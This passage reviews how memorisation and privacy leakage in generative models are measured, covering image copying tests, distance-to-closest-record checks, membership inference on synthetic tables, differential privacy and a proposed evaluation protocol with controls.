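With 61 images, a 5% cut-off for each would produce about three false alarms if none were memorised. Majhi and Bagchi therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the images it selects to 5%. It selected 36 of the 61. As a check, they randomly divided the controls 20,000 times, treating 61 as suspects and the other 239 as the reference. The procedure selected any controls in only 0.01% of these divisions.

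A shortcut in building the reference also caused errors. When the researchers took medians over single pictures drawn from many captions, the procedure selected 47 images. Some captions lead to pictures that resemble their source more than others do, and mixing captions averages out this variation. The medians had a standard deviation of 0.016 in the mixed reference, compared with 0.050 when each came from a single caption. Adding captions improves the reference, but adding pictures per caption does not help much. For the suspected images, two pictures each were enough to find about 37 of the 61.

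The median identifies images that the model typically reproduces. MemBench's own rule flags an image as memorised if any generated picture has a similarity above 0.5, so it also catches occasional copies, but it has no error rate. It flagged 39 images. When Majhi and Bagchi compared each image's highest similarity with the controls' highest similarities, about 46 images passed.

The two measures disagree about how well attempts to prevent copying work. Adding four random words to each prompt reduced the number of images flagged by MemBench's rule from 39 to 22 and the number selected by the median test from 36 to 11. A method that adjusts the model's internal representation of the prompt stopped typical copying, reducing the median test's count to 0, but apparently not occasional copying, since MemBench's rule still flagged 21 images.

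The test can only find copies of images on the evaluator's list. For Stable Diffusion 2, Majhi and Bagchi matched prompts to 164 source images. The test selected none of them, although 1,184 of the 1,576 generated pictures closely resembled some image on the list. The model had memorised layouts that many training images share, such as one room photographed with different floorings, so a prompt produced the room but not the flooring in its matched photograph. When the researchers compared each picture with every image on the list, 189 of 197 prompts stood out. They report this result with caution because their control captions were not mostly about flooring.

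Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, use a similar reference to detect a copy while the model is still generating it. Their model makes a small image in 18 steps, and a separate network scores the risk of copying after each one. Eighteen independent checks with a 5% false-alarm rate would give at least one false alarm 60% of the time. They instead record the highest score over all 18 steps for each of 383 images known not to be copies, and set the alarm threshold at the level that about 5% of these images exceed. This threshold gave false alarms on 4.4% or 5.0% of new images, depending on the signal, and caught more than 99% of copies. They left out images of intermediate similarity, which are the hard cases, and tested only one CIFAR-10 model.

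### A calibrated index for medical scans

Resemblance between medical scans is especially hard to interpret because any two brain scans look alike. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* scores each scan in four steps.

1. Pass the scan through a network trained on MRI images and take its features at three depths, from fine texture to overall anatomy.
2. At each depth, rescale the features so that they are uncorrelated in T, and find the highest cosine similarity to any training scan.
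3. Combine the three similarities into one number, s, by taking their geometric mean. A scan gets a high s only if it is close to a training scan at all three depths.
4. Repeatedly draw random subsets of T, compare them with one another in the same way, and note the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the results. The index is MI = (s − μ)/σ.

A second version, −tanh(MI), maps the index to a scale from −1 (a likely copy) to +1 (a novel scan), where 0 is intended to represent the typical similarity between unrelated training scans.

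The researchers tested the index on brain, knee and spine scans by replacing between 5% and 45% of the test scans with training scans, some of them altered. The index separated the planted scans perfectly from the rest when the planted scans were unaltered, rescaled in brightness or slightly noisy. Its AUC fell to 0.87 after a rotation of up to 3 degrees, 0.76 after up to 5 degrees and about 0.73 after a flip, so a generator that mirrored its training scans could often escape detection. Because the planted scans were real, the experiment does not show how well the index finds the imperfect copies that a generator makes.

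The index also needs careful calibration. Clean scans scored between 0.70 and 0.74 on the squeezed scale in all three datasets, rather than 0, and the researchers do not explain why. They suggest a cut-off of 0.68, just below these scores, which works only if clean scans from a new hospital also score about 0.7. An evaluator can check this with held-out scans. The researchers also report that the index varies 7 to 18 times less than C_T when the planted scans are altered in different ways, but part of this difference comes from the scales, because C_T has no fixed range.

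FID improved as the researchers planted more training scans. *Metrics that matter* (2025) found that FID and three related distances also improved with more duplication, while authenticity fell. It also trained a network to outline structures in the scans, and the network's score stayed close to its baseline of 0.907 at every level of duplication, so measuring usefulness for a task did not reveal the copying either.

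However, copying does not always improve FID. In *From Modes to Memories* (2026), a model trained on CIFAR-10 with some images repeated many times produced 16,605 copies among 50,000 generated images. Its FID was 26.46, compared with 3.90 for a control model and 4.70 when the copies were left out. The planted MRI scans were random draws from T, so they brought the test set closer to T as a whole, whereas the CIFAR-10 model copied the same repeated images many times, which distorted the mix of its output.

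### What the model would do without the item

Relabelling shows whether a model's output depends on T as a whole, but not how much it depends on a particular item. Researchers can measure this by comparing models trained with and without the item. Van den Burg and Williams did so with their leave-one-out score, which they estimated from 100 training runs.

They also checked whether measuring distances between images could replace this retraining. For each training photograph in a collection of 162,770 celebrity faces, they divided its distance to the nearest validation image by its distance to the nearest generated image. A ratio above 1 is supposed to suggest memorisation, but the ratio did not correlate strongly with the score they got from retraining.

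A kernel density estimator with a narrow bump centred on each of 60,000 handwritten digits depends heavily on every digit, but it produces a near-copy of any particular digit only about once in 60,000 draws. A sample of 10,000 images will therefore usually contain no near-copy of a given digit.

Van den Burg and Williams found that the density a model assigns to an example can depend strongly on whether the model was trained on it, even without the usual signs of overfitting. They trained a variational autoencoder on handwritten digits with a low learning rate, which kept the training and test losses close together. One digit nevertheless had a log-density of about −178 when left out of training and −97 when included. Including the digit changed its density from that of an extreme outlier to that of an ordinary example of its kind.

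Leave-one-out scores can miss copying when the training set T contains duplicates. If T contains a photograph twice, removing one copy has little effect on the model, so the score is low even if the model often reproduces the photograph. A distance test would easily detect those reproductions. Evaluators who use leave-one-out scores should therefore remove all copies of an item together.

Researchers who study language models call the corresponding measure counterfactual memorisation. It is how much more accurate models are on a text, on average, when their random training subsets contain the text than when they do not. A model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because it memorised one document, or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. In the second case, the model would do equally well without the document, so the measure is close to 0.

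The cost of retraining is the main obstacle. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, had to retrain a small language model 50 times to measure 50 phrases. They propose a substitute that needs only the finished model. For a training text with opening p and continuation s, they calculate

P(s | p)/P(s)

where P(s | p) is the model's probability of continuing p with s, and P(s) is its average probability of producing s after openings drawn at random from the training data. A ratio near 1 means that the model is about as likely to write s anywhere. For example, the name of the special prosecutor Leon Jaworski had a ratio of 3, while the model number of a computer power supply had a ratio of 1,560.

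The ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation on the 50 phrases. Tiwari and colleagues then applied it to the language models Llama and OPT. They counted a text as memorised only if the model was reasonably likely to produce the exact continuation and the ratio exceeded a threshold. In the largest models, 55% to 90% of the texts that met the first condition failed the second. Even in a collection of texts that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed it.

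These percentages depend on the threshold, which Tiwari and colleagues set at the average ratio for phrases that are easy to predict. They note that this does not guarantee a particular false positive rate. The ratio also compares two probabilities from one model that has already seen the text, and training on a text can raise both P(s) and P(s | p). It is therefore better for ranking texts than for deciding whether the model would have produced a particular text without having seen it.

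## Does passing a distance test show that personal data are safe?

Passing a distance test does not show that personal data are safe. A pass is good evidence that a model has not copied its training set wholesale, but weak evidence that any one person's data are safe. Researchers have worked out who was in the training set from generated tables that passed all the usual distance tests.

### The argument from plausible deniability

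Platzer and Reutterer make the best case for the distance test. They argue that if about half of the generated records lie closer to T than to an equally large held-out set (H), then T and H are interchangeable with respect to the generated sample (G), so G gives no basis for guessing who was in T. By this argument, a patient who finds a generated record much like her own can treat the likeness as a coincidence, because people outside T would find such records just as often.

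In their experiments, the test flagged one of seven generators as risky. Across four tables, synthpop produced records closer to T than to H, while the other six produced records about equally close to both. They also tried an older way of disguising data, which replaces some values in real rows with values from other rows. The test detected these altered copies until so many values had been replaced that the table had lost most of its usefulness.

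The share, computed over all of G, does not show that every person in T has deniability, because it depends only on which set contains each generated record's nearest neighbour. Even if 1,000 generated records split 500 to 500, one of them can contain a detail that only one person in T has.

Deleting generated rows that exactly match training rows does not help, because their absence can reveal that someone was in the training data, as Platzer and Reutterer warn. If one person in 1,000 has a certain combination of values, about 100 of 100,000 generated rows should have it, and if none does, a filter has probably removed them. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Similarity-based Privacy Metrics*, applied a stricter filter, which also removes near matches, to points in a plane. They call the result "Swiss cheese" because the filter leaves holes around training points.

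### Testing whether someone can tell

Membership inference tests the promise directly. An attacker who has G and one person's record guesses whether that record was in T. A correct guess can do harm by itself. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (Pathak and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a dataset whose members all have HIV, so learning that someone's record is in it reveals their HIV status.

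Data owners can simulate the attack before a release. In the most thorough version, they train the generator many times, including the person's record in T half the time, and measure how well an attacker can tell the two kinds of output apart. The usual metric is again the AUC, which here is the probability that the attacker gives a higher score to a random table generated with the record in T than to a random one generated without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 0.8 means the attacker ranks four out of five such pairs correctly.

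### Tables that passed and still exposed people

Yao, Krčo and colleagues (*The DCR Delusion*, 2025) compared this kind of attack with the distance tests. They used three established generators: one that draws every column independently, one that models which columns depend on which (BayNet), and a generative adversarial network for tables (CTGAN). They trained each generator separately on the Adult census table, a bank's marketing records and a UK census sample. In each of the nine combinations, they attacked the 100 training records that a vulnerability score ranked as most exposed.

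They also ran three pass-or-fail tests on the generated tables. Two compare G with H at the 5th percentile, one using the distance to closest record (DCR) and the other the ratio of the nearest to the second-nearest distance. The third counts exact matches. In seven of the nine combinations, every table passed all three tests. In the other two, both using BayNet, 12% of the UK census tables and 0.4% of the bank tables failed at least one test. Yet in most combinations the attack reached an AUC of at least 0.6 for a significant fraction of the records. On the UK census tables from BayNet, the attack worked as well against the tables that passed all three tests as against the whole set.

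Yao and colleagues had deliberately chosen exposed records, so for BayNet on Adult they repeated the attack on all 1,000 training records. Every table passed the tests again. The AUC was at least 0.6 for 200 records and at least 0.8 for 54 of those. Chance cannot explain these numbers, because each AUC came from 1,000 tables, and an attack no better than guessing would score between about 0.46 and 0.54 for 95% of records.

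A generator that fits badly can also pass a 5th-percentile test more easily. A perfect generator's 5th percentile would differ from H's only by chance, so the generator would fail about half the time, ignoring ties. Generators that always pass probably place their records farther from T than real people's records are, and this extra distance can hide a leak. Yao and colleagues tried every percentile from 0 to 10 for BayNet on Adult, and every table still passed.

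They found the same problem with two diffusion models for tables, TabDDPM and ClavaDDPM. They trained ten of each, and all 20 generated tables passed the DCR test. Each attack tried to pick out 200 members of T from a mixture with 200 outsiders. Attacks that used only the generated table identified more than 5% of the members in most cases without wrongly naming any outsider. Attacks with access to the model itself identified more than 20% of the members, or over 40 people, for all ten TabDDPM models and more than half of the ClavaDDPM models. An attacker could not be certain of these guesses, because a test with 200 outsiders cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of about 1%.

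### The only person from the Netherlands

The most exposed record that Yao and colleagues found had an AUC of 0.94, for tables that CTGAN generated from Adult. It is the only record in Adult whose country of origin is "Holland-Netherlands". That country appeared in 92% of the generated tables when the record was in T and in none when it was not. Anyone who found it in a generated table could therefore tell that this person was in T. By my calculation, a rule that only checks for the country would have an AUC of 0.96.

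A distance test cannot detect this because it adds up differences over all 15 columns with equal weight. Suppose one generated row has the rare country but matches the person in only three other columns, so it differs in 11. Another has the wrong country but matches in 12 columns, so it differs in three. The second row is much closer to the person by this measure, although the first row exposes them. In Yao and colleagues' tables, the rows with the rare country were not the closest to the person's record.

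Haney, Pujol and Ted describe a likely cause in *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*. Some generators take their list of possible values from the training data, so a value that only one person has can appear in the output only if that person's record was in the training data. A publisher could fix the list of countries in advance or check for unique values. Yao and colleagues reply that such a check covers one kind of leak, while others come from combinations of values nobody thought to check.

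### When the test itself leaks

Ganev and De Cristofaro object to using these tests as a guarantee of privacy. They reviewed twelve companies that sell generated data or the tools to make it, and found that five offered no differential privacy and relied on similarity tests or filters. They argue that a pass applies to only one table, but the same model can produce any number of tables, and each release can reveal a little more. The tests also do not compare results with and without a given person in T.

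The test results can themselves leak information about T, because they are computed from T without added noise. If someone can run the test repeatedly on tables they choose, changes in the result reveal which records are in T. Across five generators and five datasets, Ganev and De Cristofaro used this access to reconstruct between 78% and 100% of the outliers in T. Each attack used a single trained generator and only tables that had passed the tests.

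Many readers of a published table will not have the access this attack needs. A hospital that releases one table and keeps its test results private is not exposed to it. The companies' customers may be exposed, since they can often generate data freely and see the scores. Yao and colleagues' attacks don't need the test results, so their findings also apply to a single release.

### Comparisons against a known risk

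Distance tests detect large leaks well. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* planted real training records in tables of other real records and checked whether each measure responded. The distance score rose from about 0 with no planted records to 1 when the output contained all of T. In another experiment, the researchers overtrained a generator based on a language model until its error on new data doubled, and the score rose from about 0 to between 0.48 and 0.57. Simple attacks gave similar results but often took much longer. On a table of Texas hospital patients, one attack took 35 minutes, compared with about two for the distance score.

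The paper concludes that the distance measures are better on speed and stability. But its smallest planted leak was 20% of T, so it shows that the measures detect large-scale copying but does not show that they detect the exposure of a few people. It also left out attacks that retrain the generator, which were the attacks that exposed people in Yao and colleagues' tables.

Several of the researchers work at Aindo, a company that sells generated data. *ReMIA* (Scassola, Coser and Saccani, 2026), a later paper from the same company, reached a less favourable result. Its test is meant to be nearly as sensitive as a full attack while needing much less computation. The researchers train the generator on data from two different sets of real people, then train a classifier to tell the two generated tables apart. If the classifier can also tell which set a real person came from, the generator has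 passed on information about individuals.

The table gives some of their results for Adult, with 1,000 training records. All scores are AUCs. The last two columns give the scores of a full attack on a typical record and on the most unusual one.

| Generator | Distance test | ReMIA | Attack on a typical record | Attack on the most unusual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayNet | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
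| SynthPop | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| ARF (random forests) | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| CTGAN | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| PrivBayes, ε = 10 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Across 33 combinations of generator and dataset, ReMIA found a risk in 24 and the distance test found a risk in three. A score above 0.5 in every repetition counted as a risk. If there were four independent repetitions, chance alone would produce this result in about two of the 33 cases. The comparison is somewhat unfair to distance tests because this version also responds to poor fit. If a test treats T and H alike, a generator that learned nothing about individuals scores about 0.5, but this version gave scores of 0.01 and 0.13. A version that treats T and H alike might have found more risks.

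ReMIA needs two training runs, while the full attack needs 1,200 and at least 20 times as much extra data. Across datasets and generators, ReMIA's scores had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the full attack's scores on a typical record, but only 0.17 with its scores on the most unusual record. ReMIA is therefore a reasonable guide to the risk for ordinary people, but a poor one for those most exposed.

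### Which records are most exposed

In tables, unusual records are usually the easiest to detect. For SynthPop, the attack had an AUC of 0.79 on the most unusual record and 0.67 on a typical one. An unusual record has few neighbours in T, so it probably led to any generated record near it, whereas a generated record near a typical one could have come from any of its many neighbours.

Ordinary people are at risk as well as unusual ones. BayNet exposed the typical record almost as much as the unusual one. In Yao and colleagues' full count, many vulnerable records were not among the 100 that the vulnerability score had picked. Removing the most unusual records before training does not reliably weaken attacks. When *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* removed up to 10% of them, most attacks on the Texas table became much weaker, but only one attack did on the other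 two tables.

Diffusion models seem to copy images in the opposite order. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained models on 20,000 strings of symbols and recorded when each string first appeared in the output. Strings made of common parts appeared first, although T contained no duplicates. They found the same pattern with 10,000 photographs of celebrities, estimating each photograph's rarity from labels such as "bald".

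The two findings are compatible because they concern different senses of memorisation. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured whether a model reproduces its training examples, while membership inference measures whether a model discloses that a particular record was in its training data. A model may copy a typical face early in training, while a table generator may reveal an unusual person's presence in the data by producing one rare value, without copying the rest of the record. The image result also comes from one type of model, so it may not hold for other generators.

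Their experiment gives a further reason not to rely on a search for copies. The models began to repeat fragments of training strings before they produced any complete string from T. To separate this from coincidence, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared the share of generated fragments that occur in T with the share expected from a fair sampler:

λ = (observed share − expected share)/(1 − expected share)

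If 40% of the possible fragments occur in T and 55% of the generated ones do, λ is 0.15/0.6 = 0.25. The output looks like a mixture of 25% copied fragments and 75% fair ones, even if no complete string matches.

### How much an attack depends on the attacker

Inference tests have the opposite weakness to distance tests. A successful attack proves a leak, but a failed one may only mean that the attack was poor. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Synthetic Data*, Fantino, Rondina and colleagues (2026) ran four attacks that need little computation on CTGAN and found AUCs below 0.6 on all three datasets. They concluded that CTGAN was a promising choice for sensitive data, although it is the same generator whose output exposed the person from the Netherlands.

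The difference arises partly because Fantino and colleagues calculated one AUC over a large random group of people, whereas Yao and colleagues calculated one for each person. If an attack identifies 1% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else, its AUC over the whole group is 0.505, which a data owner would probably take to mean that the data are safe.

Fantino and colleagues also compared the attacks with three distance-based privacy metrics. The metrics followed the broad trend, with high values for the weakest generator. But they were also high for one autoencoder, probably because its output covered only part of the real data, even though the attacks could not identify its training records. A distance test can therefore falsely indicate a leak as well as miss one.

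Haney and colleagues report that they could attack every combination of generator and dataset they tried, often when open-source metrics with default settings had rated the generator safe. No single attack worked best everywhere, and the results depended heavily on which records they targeted and how much the attacker knew. A positive control can show whether the attacks would detect outright copying. Nnona provides one by running the same attacks on real training rows presented as generated ones.

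Defenders of simple tests reply that some of these attackers are unrealistic. The test in European data protection law is whether someone could identify a person by means "reasonably likely" to be used, and *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* argues that attacks that need heavy computing may not qualify. That is a fair objection to an attack that trains 1,000 models, but it doesn't apply to the Dutch record, because anyone with a spreadsheet can search a column for a rare country.

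An attack can also succeed without a leak. Suppose an attacker uses G to guess incomes and is right for 70% of the people in T. If the same method is right for 68% of the people in H, most of its success comes from general patterns, such as the link between education and income. Only the excess of 2 percentage points counts as evidence of a leak, and it is (70 − 68)/(100 − 68), or about 6%, of the largest possible excess.

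### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits every attacker at once, including those nobody has thought of. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let A be the whole random process that turns a training set into a release. The process is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible releases,

P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

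This means that adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. If δ is 0 and the attacker starts out believing there is a 50% chance that a person is in T, the attacker's guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). This limit is 73% for ε = 1, 88% for ε = 2 and 99.995% for ε = 10.

A large ε therefore guarantees almost nothing, although the generator may still resist attack in practice. Scassola and colleagues' attacks on PrivBayes, a differentially private version of BayNet, had an AUC of about 0.51 at ε = 10, but the attack on the unusual record reached 0.80 at ε = 1,000. Haney and colleagues explain that the guarantee and the measured risk differ because differential privacy gives an upper limit on the risk, while a simulated attack gives a lower limit.

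Differential privacy worsens the fit because the noise that hides one person also hides rare patterns. In *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics*, both differentially private generators produced output too inaccurate to be useful. Scassola and colleagues found that every generator without a significant privacy risk produced poor data. The loss of fit is smaller for simple statistics. In Nnona's comparison, the differentially private generator AIM nearly matched a real sample on individual columns of the Adult dataset, but Tran and colleagues' predictor of drawn letters performed poorly when trained on AIM's output.

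The guarantee also covers only the steps that add noise. Ganev and De Cristofaro's reconstruction still worked on differentially private generators, because the distance tests used T directly and the attacker could see their results. Adding noise to the tests would restore the guarantee, but each new test would use part of the privacy budget, limiting how many tables the owner could release.

### Which claim each result can support

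In *An Energy-Driven Framework For Privacy-Aware Synthetic Data Generation*, Massoli and Spagnuolo (2026) report that their attacks performed close to chance. They treat this as limited evidence about the attacks they ran and do not claim a formal guarantee. They also note that an exact match does not prove memorisation, since two people can share the same values, and that the absence of matches does not prove privacy. The table gives similarly cautious wording for each kind of result.

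| Result | Claim it supports | Claim it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| G is as close to H as to T | The model did not copy a large part of T | Nobody in T is recognisable |
| An attack fails | This attacker learned little about these records | A better-informed attacker would also fail |
| An attack succeeds and a control on H does not | The release exposes at least these people | Everyone else is safe |
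| Differential privacy with a small ε covers every step | No attacker can learn much from one record's presence | The data are accurate enough to use |

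## How are the checks combined, and how is the result read?

Evaluators have to read the two results together, because a generator that copies its training data can pass a fit test and one that fits badly can pass a copying test. In a 2021 benchmark, Platzer and Reutterer plotted each generator's fit against its closeness to the training set (T), using held-out data (H) as the target.

### A benchmark with a target

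Platzer and Reutterer used four public tables: the Adult census data, a bank's marketing records, credit card customers and visits to an online shop. The tables had 12,330 to 48,842 records and 15 to 24 columns. They split each table at random into equal halves, T and H, trained seven generators on T with default settings, and drew 50,000 records from each generator.

As controls, they made noisy copies of T. For each copy, they drew 50,000 rows of T and replaced each value, with a fixed probability between 10% and 90%, by the same column's value from another row. This keeps every column's distribution but weakens the dependence between columns, so at 90% the columns are almost independent.

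The preprint *Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) measures fit by dividing each generator's average TVD over triples of columns by that of H. It measures copying by the share of generated records closer to T than to H, with ties counted as half for each. The distance between two rows is the number of columns in which they differ after binning. The preprint gives the full results, and the table shows some of those for Adult.

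| Data | Average TVD, triples | Ratio to held-out data | Share closer to T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | 2.1% | 1.0 | 50.0% |
| MOSTLY AI | 2.4% | 1.1 | 50.6% |
| synthpop | 1.9% | 0.9 | 58.0% |
| Gretel | 8.1% | 3.9 | 50.2% |
| CTGAN | 26.3% | 12.5 | 50.4% |
| TVAE | 49.3% | 23.5 | 49.9% |
| T with 10% of values replaced | 3.0% | 1.4 | 94.3% |
| T with 50% of values replaced | 10.6% | 5.0 | 59.2% |
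| T with 90% of values replaced | 13.9% | 6.6 | 49.8% |

The plot has the ratio on one axis and the share on the other. Held-out data lie at a ratio of 1 and a share of 50%, and a good generator should land at the same point, which Platzer and Reutterer call the "north star".

synthpop fitted about as well as held-out data, but between 58% and 60% of its records were closer to T on all four tables. A mixture of 16% exact copies and 84% fresh records would also give a share of 58%. The other six generators had shares between 49.5% and 52.4%.

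The noisy copies show how many values must change before the test no longer detects a copied row. On Adult, the share of rows closer to T than to H came close to 50% only after 70% of the values had changed. The credit card table has 24 columns, so a row with half its values replaced still keeps about 12 original ones, and 90% of these rows were closer to T than to H. Their error on triples was already 25.3%, ten times that of held-out data.

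A share near 50% is much less impressive when the fit is poor. Four of the six generators that passed the copying test had errors between 26% and 49% on Adult's triples, while a copy of T with 90% of its values replaced had an error of 14%. These four generators reproduced the links between columns, and often the columns themselves, so badly that their records were unlikely to lie near any particular person in T.

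Small deviations from 50% are harder to judge. MOSTLY AI's generator scored 50.6%, 50.7%, 51.1% and 50.9% on the four tables. With 50,000 independent records, the standard error would be 0.22 percentage points, which would put the highest score five standard errors above 50%. That overstates the evidence, because many generated records share a nearest neighbour and all results for a table depend on one random split. Platzer and Reutterer did not repeat the splits, so the scores could reflect chance or a slight dependence on T.

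Platzer works at MOSTLY AI, which made the generator closest to the target. Default settings may also favour a company whose defaults suit such tables. Platzer and Reutterer published their data and code, so others can repeat the comparison.

### A protocol in order

This benchmark contains most of a good protocol. With the corrections from earlier sections, the steps are as follows.

1. Fix the split. Remove repeated entries of the same photograph or person, then divide the data at random, by person, into T, H and a validation set for tuning.
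2. Fix the metrics and cut-offs before generating anything. This includes the bins, the feature network, the size of the generated sample (G) and the results that would stop a release.
3. Run the controls through the same code as the model. Use a fresh held-out sample, a replay of T, T with noise, and a table with every column drawn independently.
4. Measure fit, overall and within each important subgroup.
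5. Test for copying, with one test for overall closeness to T and another for near-duplicates.
6. Inspect the items that the tests flag.
7. Report each result with its uncertainty and next to the controls.

An evaluator who sets the cut-offs after seeing the results can nearly always find some that the preferred model meets. Tuning can also weaken a privacy guarantee. In *Evaluating the quality of tabular synthetic data in health care*, Nanevski, Mohebi and colleagues (2026) chose the privacy parameter ε of one differentially private generator separately for each dataset, based on how well a predictor trained on its output performed. Every trial run on the real data uses some privacy budget, so the ε of the chosen run understates the total unless the selection is itself private. After abandoning one attempt on a health survey, Nnona included it in the total. That attempt and the rerun each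 used a budget of up to 2, so the reported total was at most 4.

The four controls have predictable results. The held-out sample should be at the reference value on every measure. A replay of T should have the best possible fit to T and the worst copying result. As noise increases, both the fit and the signs of copying should weaken. Independent columns should match T on each column alone but not on combinations of columns, and should show no copying. If any control gives a different result, the evaluator should repair the test before applying it to the model.

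Flagged items often have an explanation other than copying. Nnona fine-tuned a language model to generate Adult rows under differential privacy. The median distance from the generated rows to T was 0.105, compared with 0.145 for real held-out rows, which suggested copying. When Nnona used sets of equal size for T and H, the generated rows were about equally close to both, so the model was producing typical rows.

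Inspection can also reveal copying that a score has missed. Nnona had a commercial language model write rows from the column names alone. Most of them were copies from the public file, yet they had the lowest membership inference score of the 14 Adult tables that Nnona attacked. The attacks tested 6,000 randomly chosen people, while nearly all the copies came from about two dozen rows. Sorting the output by frequency would have shown the same rows repeated many times.

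Uncertainty comes from both the data split and the generated sample. On the health survey, Nnona trained predictors on 1,000 generated rows and on 1,000 real ones. For one type of predictor, the gap in AUC averaged about 0.03 over three splits but was 0.073 on one. Nnona treats a difference between two methods as replicated when it has the same sign on all three splits. A difference between two equally good methods would meet that standard 25% of the time, so three splits are only just enough to show that a result is unstable.

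### Why a test needs a control that should fail

If a copying test finds nothing, the model may not be copying, or the test may be too weak. Running the test on a positive control, a dataset with a known fault, shows which explanation is plausible.

For Adult, Nnona used 900 random rows from T and the records of 200 people, who would later be targets for identification, in place of generated rows. Nnona then ran four membership inference attacks to separate 3,000 people in T from 3,000 in H. The reported score for each attack is its advantage, which is twice the distance of its AUC from 0.5, so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect separation.

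The simplest attack looks for exact matches. Its advantage against this control was only 0.098, even though every row was copied from T. The control contained the records of only about 300 of the 3,000 people, so the attack could not detect the other 2,700. The same attack reached 0.48 on the health survey, where T has only 2,999 people. An exact-match advantage of 0.1 is therefore not evidence of safety, because a generator that copies outright can score that low.

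The other three attacks also detected the control on both tables, which makes their low scores on the real generators more informative. On the bank's marketing table, where T has 36,168 rows, the attacks detected the control only weakly, so finding no copying there is weaker evidence that there was none.

Measures of fit also need controls that should fail. Nnona took 1,000 real Adult rows and shuffled the outcome column, which records whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. Shuffling destroys every link between income and the other columns.

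| Measure | Real rows | Same rows, outcome shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| TVD, single columns (lower is better) | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| TVD, pairs of columns (lower is better) | 0.061 | 0.069 |
| Error in outcome rates by group (lower is better) | 0.031 | 0.146 |
| AUC of a random forest trained on the rows (higher is better) | 0.892 | 0.508 |

The single-column score hardly changed. The pair score also changed little, because only 14 of the 105 pairs include the outcome. A table that was useless for predicting income would therefore have passed the marginal checks. Nnona concludes that no marginal measure should be used on its own.

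### Five models in one table

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the results fit together. T, H and G each have 10,000 records. The marginal ratio is the measure of fit from the 2021 benchmark, and coverage uses H as the real set with k = 5. The last column counts the generated records that are near-duplicates of a record in T, with the count for H in brackets.

| Model | Marginal ratio | Coverage | Share closer to T | Near-duplicates of T (of H) |
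|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh real sample | 1.0 | 0.97 | 50.0% | 12 (12) |
| Good model | 1.1 | 0.96 | 50.3% | 14 (12) |
| Copier | 0.0 | 0.97 | 100% | 10,000 (12) |
| Noisy copier | 1.4 | 0.97 | 82% | 15 (12) |
| Blurred model | 2.5 | 0.80 | 50.1% | 1 (1) |
| Model missing a subgroup | 1.2 | 0.94 | 50.2% | 13 (12) |

The good model is close to the fresh real sample in every column. Its share of 50.3% is within one standard error of 50%, since the standard error for 10,000 records is 0.5 points.

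The copier outputs each training record once. It matches T's marginals exactly, which no independent sample of this size would do, and its coverage equals that of fresh data. An evaluator who looked only at the two fit columns would choose the copier.

An evaluator needs both tests because each can miss copying that the other detects. The noisy copier changes each copied record just enough to move it beyond the near-duplicate distance, so its count looks normal. Its share is still high, at 82%, because each altered record remains closer to its source than to most other people's records. Rare exact copying affects the count more than the share. If 1% of the good model's output were exact copies, its near-duplicate count would jump to about 114, but its share would rise only to about 50.8%.

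The blurred model has copied nothing and passes both copying tests easily. Its records fall between those of real people, so they include even fewer near-duplicates than fresh data would. The marginal ratio and the coverage, however, show that it is a poor model.

The model that misses a subgroup is the hardest to catch. Suppose it generates nobody over 85, a group that makes up 3% of the population. Its coverage falls from 0.97 to 0.94, and a reader would probably accept all four numbers. Coverage calculated only for people over 85 would be close to 0. Nnona found that one version of the CoRTeC generator produced no rows for some groups of people, while every check on the table as a whole still passed. Nnona's software now does not use that version when coverage is too low.

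### How an average can put the copier ahead

An evaluator may want to reduce such a table to one number per model. Suppose the fit score is the average of two parts, each capped at 1: 1 divided by the marginal ratio, and coverage divided by 0.97. The copying score is 1 when the share closer to T is 50% and falls linearly to 0 at 100%. The next table combines the two scores using two sets of weights.

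| Model | Fit score | Copying score | 80% fit, 20% copying | 50% fit, 50% copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good model | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Model missing a subgroup | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Copier | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Noisy copier | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Blurred model | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

Both copiers beat the blurred model, which does not copy, when fit has 80% of the weight, but lose to it when the weights are equal. The copier overtakes the blurred model when fit has more than about 72% of the weight, and the data give no basis for deciding whether 72% is too much. The model that generates no one over 85 comes second under both sets of weights.

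A published score shows the same weakness in a milder form. Dziarmaga, Kądziołka and colleagues (2025), in *PALATE*, average a fit term and a copying term with equal weights, and lower is better. When T and H samples are the same size, the copying term is

D(H, G) / (D(H, G) + D(T, G))

where D is a distance between sets of images in a feature space. The term is 0.5 when G is equally far from both sets and 1 when G copies T. The combined score worsened steadily as the researchers mixed training images into generated ones, so it does penalise copying on a large scale.

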